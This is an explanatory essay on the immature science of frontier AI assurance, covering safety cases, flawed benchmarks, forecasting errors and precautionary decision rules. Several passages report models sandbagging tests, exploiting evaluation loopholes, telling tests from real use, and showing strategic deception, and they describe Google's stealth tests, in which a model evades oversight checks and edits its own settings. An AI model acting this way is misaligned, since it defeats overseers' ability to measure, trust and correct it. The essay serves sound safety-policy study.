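# What policy should follow from the immature science of AI assurance

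## AI assurance and the gaps in its science

AI assurance is the practice of giving others justified confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. They may be a company's board, a regulator, a customer or the public, and they should not have to take the developer's word for it. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have done this kind of work for decades. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, have done it for a few years, and nobody can yet show to an aircraft engineer's standard that a highly capable general-purpose system is safe. People who agree on this still disagree about what companies and governments should do in the meantime.

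### Safety cases

The main tool that assurance specialists have adopted from older industries is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace it to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Assurance in those industries used to mean following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to ask whether the whole system was safe. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that the risk is low enough. The argument must address that outcome rather than the procedure the developer followed.

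Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free account can use. Its parts look roughly like this:

| Part | What it holds | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer asserts about the system | The yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million |
| Argument | Why the evidence is enough to support the claim | The model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of the capabilities that experts consider dangerous |
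| Evidence | Tests, expert opinion and other findings | Capability test results, reports from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of later improvements |
| Scope | The conditions under which the case holds | Access through a monitored online interface; the developer must write a new case once better tools or further training exceed a stated allowance |

They do not claim that a case like this would be sound, perhaps because observation alone could never support the number in the first row. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it takes about thirty million disaster-free years to show with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below one in ten million. The case therefore depends almost entirely on its argument. Here that is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks a capability that the harm requires, and it relies on tests of what the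 model can do.

Usually the developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer looks for holes in it, and a board or regulator decides. Safety cases have spread across industries, and practitioners mostly think they are effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence for this, and some critics think they give false comfort. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. Their open questions include how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether future models might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test.

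### Evaluations, thresholds and company frameworks

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually on tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory questions. None of these tests measures the harm directly, so someone has to argue for what the results imply about it.

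A test result also shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone with better tools, better prompts or more time may get more out of it than the testers did. Testers cannot correct for this difference, called the elicitation gap, because they would have to close it to know its size. The gap can also widen after release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts for policymakers, observe that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. A model could therefore become more capable after testing without being retrained.

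Developers tie test results to decisions through capability thresholds, stated levels of capability at which they must strengthen safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, collects the wording of these thresholds. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and it undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At its "Critical" threshold, which includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

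Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which cover all their frontier models. A safety case covers one system, but its writer must also defend the framework by explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine had set capability thresholds, eight had set conditions for halting development, and seven had stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

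It is often hard to tell what these documents commit a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, though a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and what they do may be better or worse. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Without a defined limit on risk, a developer has no clear claim with which to begin a safety case.

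Better drafting would fix some of this, but the underlying science would still be immature in three separate ways. Tests do not reliably measure what their makers claim, nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, and nobody can derive a model's behaviour from its internals.

### Measurement

Coding and mathematics should be easy to test, since a program either works or does not and a well-posed problem has an answer. In 2026 the makers and users of the leading benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) re-examined them.

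SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which counts if it passes hidden tests. Three experts vetted each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix that the problem description didn't mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for unrequested features. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so correct fixes without that function failed.

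These were the problems that a strong model found hard, not a random sample, so the 59.4% cannot stand for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, some 82 of 500 would be faulty, about 16%. Shortly before, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the estimate was 5 to 10%. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the field.)

Faults of this kind make models look weaker than they are. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which makes them look stronger. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought were almost impossible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its human-written fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. There is no way to calculate how far the two kinds of error offset each other.

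OpenAI advised developers to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice a few months later after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks.

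The mathematics case is, if anything, more awkward, because the makers had been careful. FrontierMath is a set of very hard original problems written by professional mathematicians, each reviewed by experts. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. A later Epoch AI post, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, gave a known error rate of 2% and assumed 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, a notice on the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed that June, or 42% of the 350. The set had grown since 2024, and a correction need not mean that the old answer was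 wrong. Still, the gap between 5% and 42% is more troubling than the 42% itself, because it means that the makers' estimate of their own error rate was badly off.

OpenAI considers faults in coding and mathematics tests relevant to safety. It uses results from such tests in deployment decisions under its framework, and it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. The audits did not cover tests for weapons or hacking skills, which may be better made but are harder to score, because "meaningful help to a novice" has no answer key. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

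OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI systems to find the faults, and OpenAI notes that such checks were impractical at this scale until recently. Ordinary effort will therefore probably narrow this gap sooner than the other two.

### Prediction

Companies decide to train models, and governments draft rules for them, before anyone has tested those models, so both rely on forecasts of what the models will be able to do.

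In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress, as experts had earlier on three other benchmarks.

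This example deserves limited weight because the five-year forecast was overturned by results on only a handful of questions. A reader pointed out under the post that the score is based on 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems AI systems had solved.

A later survey gives a clearer case. It asked experts to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%, here 80%). When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that on 8 May, while the survey was still open,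 METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

It does not follow that forecasters always guess low. Epoch AI and its partners looked back at what 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, had predicted for 2025:

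| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group's record is respectable, and on one benchmark it overestimated AI performance. But its forecast for Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, was 20 points too low. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which OpenAI did. Two of the benchmarks later failed audits, including FrontierMath, so the group's almost exact forecast there was of a score on a flawed test.

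Over the longer span to 2030, Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Assurance would need a validated capability model, meaning one that predicts a system's capabilities and whose errors have been measured against outcomes. Panels that publish forecasts and score them afterwards have begun to measure such errors, but so far the errors have varied too much between questions to correct for.

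### Explanation

Nobody can work out how a frontier model will behave the way an engineer can work out from drawings what load a bridge will bear, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than by a person. Bengio and colleagues find that researchers often cannot trace how a model got from an input to its output, and that developers cannot offer the robust, quantified assurances that regulators expect in mature safety-critical industries. To learn what a model will do in a situation, testers have to put it in that situation or one they hope is similar.

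Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to change this by finding the mechanisms inside the network that produce a behaviour. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), rates this as the strongest kind of evidence among current interpretation methods, but lists several weaknesses. Explanations may be incomplete or may describe something that does not cause the behaviour, and they are hard to extend to large models. Altering a mechanism may have the intended effect in one setting but not in another. The survey treats these weaknesses as open problems and does not suggest that reliable control is out of reach.

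*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some developers nonetheless now supplement their alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) with interpretability, and that interpretability can also be used to monitor models as they run. But it says the field's main goal is to find out whether new techniques have any practical advantage over existing ones, which is a modest goal for a method that a safety case might one day rest on.

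Progress here would help with the other two gaps. If researchers could detect a capability by examining a model's internals, they would not have to elicit it in a test, and the elicitation gap would matter much less. Without that ability, assurance arguments depend on test scores and forecasts, which have the errors described above.

### Responses to the gaps

People who accept this picture propose quite different things:

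- Some would let a developer proceed only on an inability argument, by showing that the system is too weak to do the harm.
- Some would add a large safety margin, a deliberate gap between the level of capability at which one acts and the level at which one thinks harm is possible.
- Supporters of a general prohibition want to ban a class of AI development for every developer until the science can meet stated conditions.
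- A milder proposal is to slow the pace, or to make a developer pause only while it lacks the safeguards that its own rule or a law requires.
- Advocates of iterative deployment would release systems in stages, watch how they behave, and correct faults before widening access.
- Others want governments to require disclosure and audits first, and to set binding limits once there is better evidence to base them on.

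## The premises that turn weak evidence into a policy

These proposals all start from the finding that the evidence is weak, but none follows from that finding alone. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that some people cite the immaturity of AI risk management as a reason to delay AI development, while others cite it as a reason to delay regulation. A policy also needs claims about what would happen if developers went ahead, what would happen if they waited, and who gets the benefit of the doubt.

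### Six premises

Most of the disagreement is about six questions. Supporters of each proposal answer several of them, though not always explicitly.

1. How large is the worst outcome, and could anyone reverse it? A company can compensate customers for leaked records, but nobody could make up for human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, makes the case that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify worldwide enforcement.
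2. Does capability grow smoothly or in jumps? If it grows smoothly, a developer who tests each model can expect the next one to be only a little stronger, and supporters of staged release generally assume this. The proposed treaty calls for conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The forecasting errors described earlier don't settle the question, since a panel can be badly wrong about a perfectly steady trend.
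3. Do dangerous faults show themselves in milder form first? If they do, small accidents give developers and governments time to react. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, warns that some risks build up without any such accident. Her comparison is with banks, which for decades held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile.
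4. Does safety science advance during a wait, or only through use? Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, observes that extra time helps only if research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how fast research does so. Karnofsky suspects that some questions, such as how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon, may have no well-grounded answer until systems that clearly pose the danger exist. On the other side, Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that the models now available have greatly raised the productivity of safety research.
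5. What do rivals do meanwhile? Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In one scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model with assumed inputs, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if everyone races, 29% if the leader pauses alone at the best moment, and 6.7% if both sides keep to a two-year pause.
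6. Who must prove the case? If a developer must show that a system is safe, weak evidence keeps the system off the market. If a government must show that it is dangerous, weak evidence lets it through.

### A small decision model

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these answers matter. Suppose that waiting a year costs *c* = 1 in lost revenue and services, and that a disaster would cause a loss of *L* = 1,000. The chance of disaster is 1% if the developer goes ahead now and 0.5% if it goes ahead after a year of safety work. Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by (0.01 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 5. This exceeds the cost of 1, so the developer should wait.

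Changing one premise at a time gives different answers:

| Premise | Chance of loss without the wait | Chance of loss after the wait | Gain from waiting | Decision when waiting costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 0.5% | 5 | Wait |
| Rivals carry on, so one developer's wait removes only a tenth as much risk | 1% | 0.95% | 0.5 | Go ahead |
| Nobody learns anything during the wait | 1% | 1% | 0 | Go ahead |
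| The worst outcome is a loss of 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | Go ahead |
| Nine dangerous faults in ten appear first in a mild form, and the developer fixes them | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5 | Go ahead |

The developer has the same test results in every row. Smooth growth in capability would have a similar effect to the last row, because it would give the developer a better chance of stopping in time. Rivals could also make waiting harmful. If the wait let a careless competitor take the lead and raised the chance of loss to 1.1%, the gain would be −1, and the wait itself would lose the developer another 1.

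In general, waiting is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than *c*/*L*, which here is 0.1 percentage points. That is a small reduction, which is why people who expect an enormous loss so often favour delay. But however large the loss, waiting is not worthwhile if it doesn't reduce the risk. The model leaves out a good deal, including the value of having the year itself and the chance to decide again at the end of it. Published economic models track risk and learning month by month, but they depend on much the same quantities.

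### Burden of proof

Nobody knows the real figures. Suppose people can say only that the wait would reduce risk by 0 to 0.5 percentage points, a gain of 0 to 5. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a method for such cases called breakeven analysis. His example is a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Officials can adopt it without knowing any probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method can't settle whether to wait, because the loss of 1 from waiting falls inside the range of possible gains.

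In that position, a developer can't show that the wait would remove less than 0.1 points of risk, and a government can't show that the wait would remove more, so whichever side has to prove its case will lose. The policy therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, even though assigning that burden adds nothing to what anyone knows about AI.

The safety case approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. Similarly, a statement from the 1998 Wingspread conference on environmental policy, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, says that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof." This is more sensibly read as requiring the proponent to prove safety to some threshold, since requiring certainty, as critics sometimes interpret it, would stop nearly everything. Whoever assigns the burden must therefore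 also specify what claim needs proof and how strong the proof must be, and neither is settled for frontier models.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, but if the product is presumed safe until proven otherwise, the company may prefer not to. This matters more for AI than for many products because the developers hold the models and most of the test results. Under one compromise in the literature, those who want regulation offer some evidence of serious harm, and the developer must supply information before it gets approval.

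Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people who want to restrict AI development must justify their estimates of the risk, because a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate that risk. A commenter under their essay made the same point.

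A government must also choose which kind of error it would rather risk. Scientists usually take more care to avoid claiming a link that doesn't exist than to avoid missing a real one, because false claims accumulate in the body of knowledge. A regulator may reasonably want the opposite, since wrongly declaring a substance safe can kill people. A government that waits for ordinary scientific proof is in effect choosing to risk missing a danger rather than raising a false alarm.

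### When nobody can defend a probability

The decision model assumed that a probability such as 1% is meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids using a physical theory and extrapolating from many small impacts. Nothing comparable exists for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters was 0.38%.

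Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports one below 1%. On their assumptions, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to detect this error with a standard scoring rule.

Tokson thinks this is too pessimistic. He would divide the problem into steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, its goals diverge from human ones, and the less capable species dies out. Each step has partial precedents, including game-playing programs that beat every human and invasive species that wiped out native ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate of the overall risk. But multiplying also compounds the uncertainty. If the probability of each step could be anything from 10% to 90%, the product could range from 0.1% to 73%.

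In this situation, people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Two ideas are meant to help with such decisions.

The precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak one, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory fall under the principle in international law, because the science remains unsettled.

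The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this rules out every option, because regulating and doing nothing both create such risks. For instance, withholding an AI model might delay a medical treatment, and releasing it might help someone make a weapon.

Defenders answer that Sunstein has attacked a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answer works well enough against the example of the delayed treatment, which is a smaller harm than extinction. It works less well if a pause would let a careless rival take the lead and cause the same catastrophe, because precaution against extinction would then count against both pausing and continuing, as Sunstein says. The strength of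 his objection to precaution about AI therefore depends largely on the premise about rivals.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

A more exact rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) illustrates it in *A core precautionary principle* with a choice between two gambles. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, most people would take the second.

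As a general rule, maximin is hard to defend. Given a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5, it picks the first, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
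- The people deciding care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin, on the ground that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But maximin gives no credit for reducing a risk. The earlier model shows this once its probabilities are gone and only the outcomes remain:

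| | Waiting prevents the loss | No loss either way | Loss either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | −1,001 |

The worst result is −1,000 if the developer goes ahead and −1,001 if it waits, because waiting loses 1 and might not prevent the disaster. Under maximin, the developer should therefore go ahead. A precaution can be the maximin choice only if it rules out the worst outcome altogether.

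An alternative rule, minimax regret, fits the cautious intuition better. Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Going ahead could bring a regret of 999 and waiting a regret of only 1, so under this rule the developer should wait. But suppose we add a fourth column, in which waiting lets a careless rival cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. The possible regret of waiting rises to 1,001, and the answer reverses. Without probabilities, the answer depends heavily on which scenarios someone is willing to put in the table.

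One of Gardiner's conditions, that probabilities be unreliable, looks easy to meet for AI. The best case that it is met comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, even though they oppose restrictions. Tokson supports maximin but weakens this part of the argument by insisting that rough estimates are possible. Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can often at least place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. If they could do that for AI, they could use something like the decision model and would have less need of maximin.

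Few would dispute that extinction is unacceptable, but whether it is a realistic threat is more contested. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a number without evidence deserves no more attention than a prediction that aliens will land. But a threat can be realistic without having a known probability. David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents and analogies. Tokson's examples are too loose to support a probability estimate, but they partly meet that standard.

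The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", which people plainly care about. A supporter of precaution can answer that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, or that a short delay gives up only a year of benefits while existing systems stay in use. The second answer is reasonable, but the problem with maximin applies here too. A one-year delay gives up little enough to satisfy the condition, but it probably wouldn't rule out the worst outcome. A lasting worldwide ban might, but it would give up benefits that many people care about a great deal. Gardiner's principle supports only measures that rule out the worst outcome without giving up much that people care about, and those are hard to find.

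Sunstein attacks the precautionary principle but still supports caution in some cases. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not mean extremely large losses. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI as an example. He also notes that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date.

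People who accept a precautionary principle still have to decide whether to apply it to each AI model or to the whole series. Vredenburgh points out that one slightly more advanced model adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a regulator who judges it alone will probably approve it. A regulator who judged the whole series might call for caution. A hundred releases that each carry a 0.01% chance of disaster together carry about a 1% chance. Since a safety case covers only one system, every system in a series could have a sound safety case while the series as a whole posed a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

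Philosophers still disagree about whether Gardiner's principle is the right one. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that it matches people's intuitions even about the environmental cases he had in mind. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers support for a milder view, which gives bad outcomes extra weight but not all the weight. This view needs at least rough probabilities, so the earlier calculation applies again. Someone who counted the loss double would value a lone developer's wait at 1 instead of 0.5, just enough to offset the downside of waiting. But if nobody learned anything during the wait, it would still gain 0, however much weight the loss received.

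## Safety cases that rest on what a system cannot do

While the science is weak, the strictest policy that still lets developers release AI systems is to accept only inability arguments. A developer would have to show that its system could not do serious harm even without any safeguards. Evidence about filters, monitoring or the system's good behaviour would not count, because nobody can yet establish how reliable these are. The rule would therefore limit capability, since the developer of a system that could do serious harm would have no permitted argument for releasing it.

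Arguments from inability appeal to cautious people because they rest on few other assumptions. If a model cannot help anyone attack a power station, it doesn't matter whether the user is malicious, whether the filter works or what aims the model picked up in training. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose an inability argument for their *Safety case template for frontier AI* because they think it is the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument.

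Several people who rely on inability arguments make a weaker claim than the strict rule. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability evaluations "suffice". It added that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on inability and think that later ones mostly won't. These are claims about what was enough for the models of the time. The strict rule follows only if an argument without a well-tested method behind it can never justify a release. AISI instead started research on what the other arguments might look like.

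### From a threat model to a claim of inability

Goemans and colleagues set out an inability argument about hacking, a field where researchers understand the near-term threats fairly well. It runs from a description of an attack to a test result and back again:

| Step | In the cyber template | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | The developer has found the threats that matter |
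| Required capability | The system raises that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above | Help below this level adds no unacceptable risk |
| Proxy task | Two sets of hacking puzzles, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them | A system that fails the puzzles would also fail at the real thing |
| Elicitation | Repeated rounds of better prompts, better tools and further training | Testers get as much out of the system as attackers would |
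| Result | The system scores no higher than an apprentice does | The testers made no serious errors in running or grading the test |
| Inference | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Everything above holds, for every threat model |

A developer cannot test every threat, so Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that AI systems and people find the same things hard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, because training may give AI systems abilities very unlike those of humans. A model might fail at a simple attack but succeed at one that nobody thought to list.

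The template deals with unlisted attacks separately. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to monitor how people use the system, to revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and to take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues warn that this plan could fail because harm may come faster than anyone can respond, or because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A promise to monitor and respond also isn't an inability argument, so a regulator who followed the strict rule and accepted only inability arguments would have to reject this part of the template or ignore novel attacks.

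The puzzles are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To interpret a system's score, testers would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same puzzles with only an internet search for help, though volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. A company that wants to release its product also has a reason to choose tasks at which the system does badly, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

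How hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker. If the attacker is skilled, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until there are no more accidental failures and further rounds bring little gain. Even then, a government might get more from the model than the testers did, because it might have a private collection of software flaws and could train the model on better examples.

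Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest attaching probabilities in future versions. For example, if a case depends on six independent claims that are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of every claim. When a claim fails, the system may still be harmless, but the developer has not shown that it is.

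### An inability argument about deception

Developers also make inability arguments about the threat of an AI system undermining the people who supervise it. Google DeepMind researchers argued in 2025 that a model could do severe harm this way by sabotaging code, research or decisions. To do so, it would need basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out and use details of the setting in which it runs. It would also need to match the best humans at stealth, meaning the ability to evade oversight. By their argument, a model that falls short on either can't do this harm, even if it is inclined to.

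Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests that follow from this. In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. For example, it plays a customer support agent who must close as many tickets as possible while following rules for handling them. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In one of the situational awareness tests, the task calls for a longer answer than the model's settings allow, so the model can succeed only if it notices the limit and edits its settings.

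Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at the tests. It solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven situational awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model was below the level at which the company could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Because the method is new, Google did not tie the results to any explicit criterion for accepting the risk.

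Google still used this conclusion to answer external testers, who had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google argued that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It was relying on the model's limited capabilities when the evidence about the model's tendencies was mixed.

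On a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. The score alone can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is worse at the task, the testers elicited less of its ability, or it deliberately underperformed.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that, because of the elicitation gap, evaluations can put a lower bound on a system's capability but not the upper bound that an inability argument needs. They think no amount of testing of the present kind would change this.

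In one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then built better software around the same model, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had relied on the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do, even without retraining.

Supporters of inability arguments can reply that testers can make the gap small with enough effort, and that for many purposes they don't need to close it. To see when this works, let *T* be the level of performance at which harm becomes possible, *e* the best performance that testers obtain, *a* the best that any attacker obtains, and *c* the best the system could give. Neither *e* nor *a* can exceed *c*. The testers observe that *e* is below *T*.

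If the threat is misuse, the developer has to show that *a* is below *T*. This follows from the test result if *a* is no greater than *e*, meaning the testers are at least as good as the attackers, and the developer doesn't need to know *c*. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle and note that testers can have advantages over attackers. A company can give testers a version of the model without safety training and let them train it further for the dangerous task, while the public gets neither.

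These advantages disappear if an attacker steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. Attackers can then do everything the testers did, with more time. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal frontier models. In 2024, they also considered it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important threats or failed to draw out what models could do.

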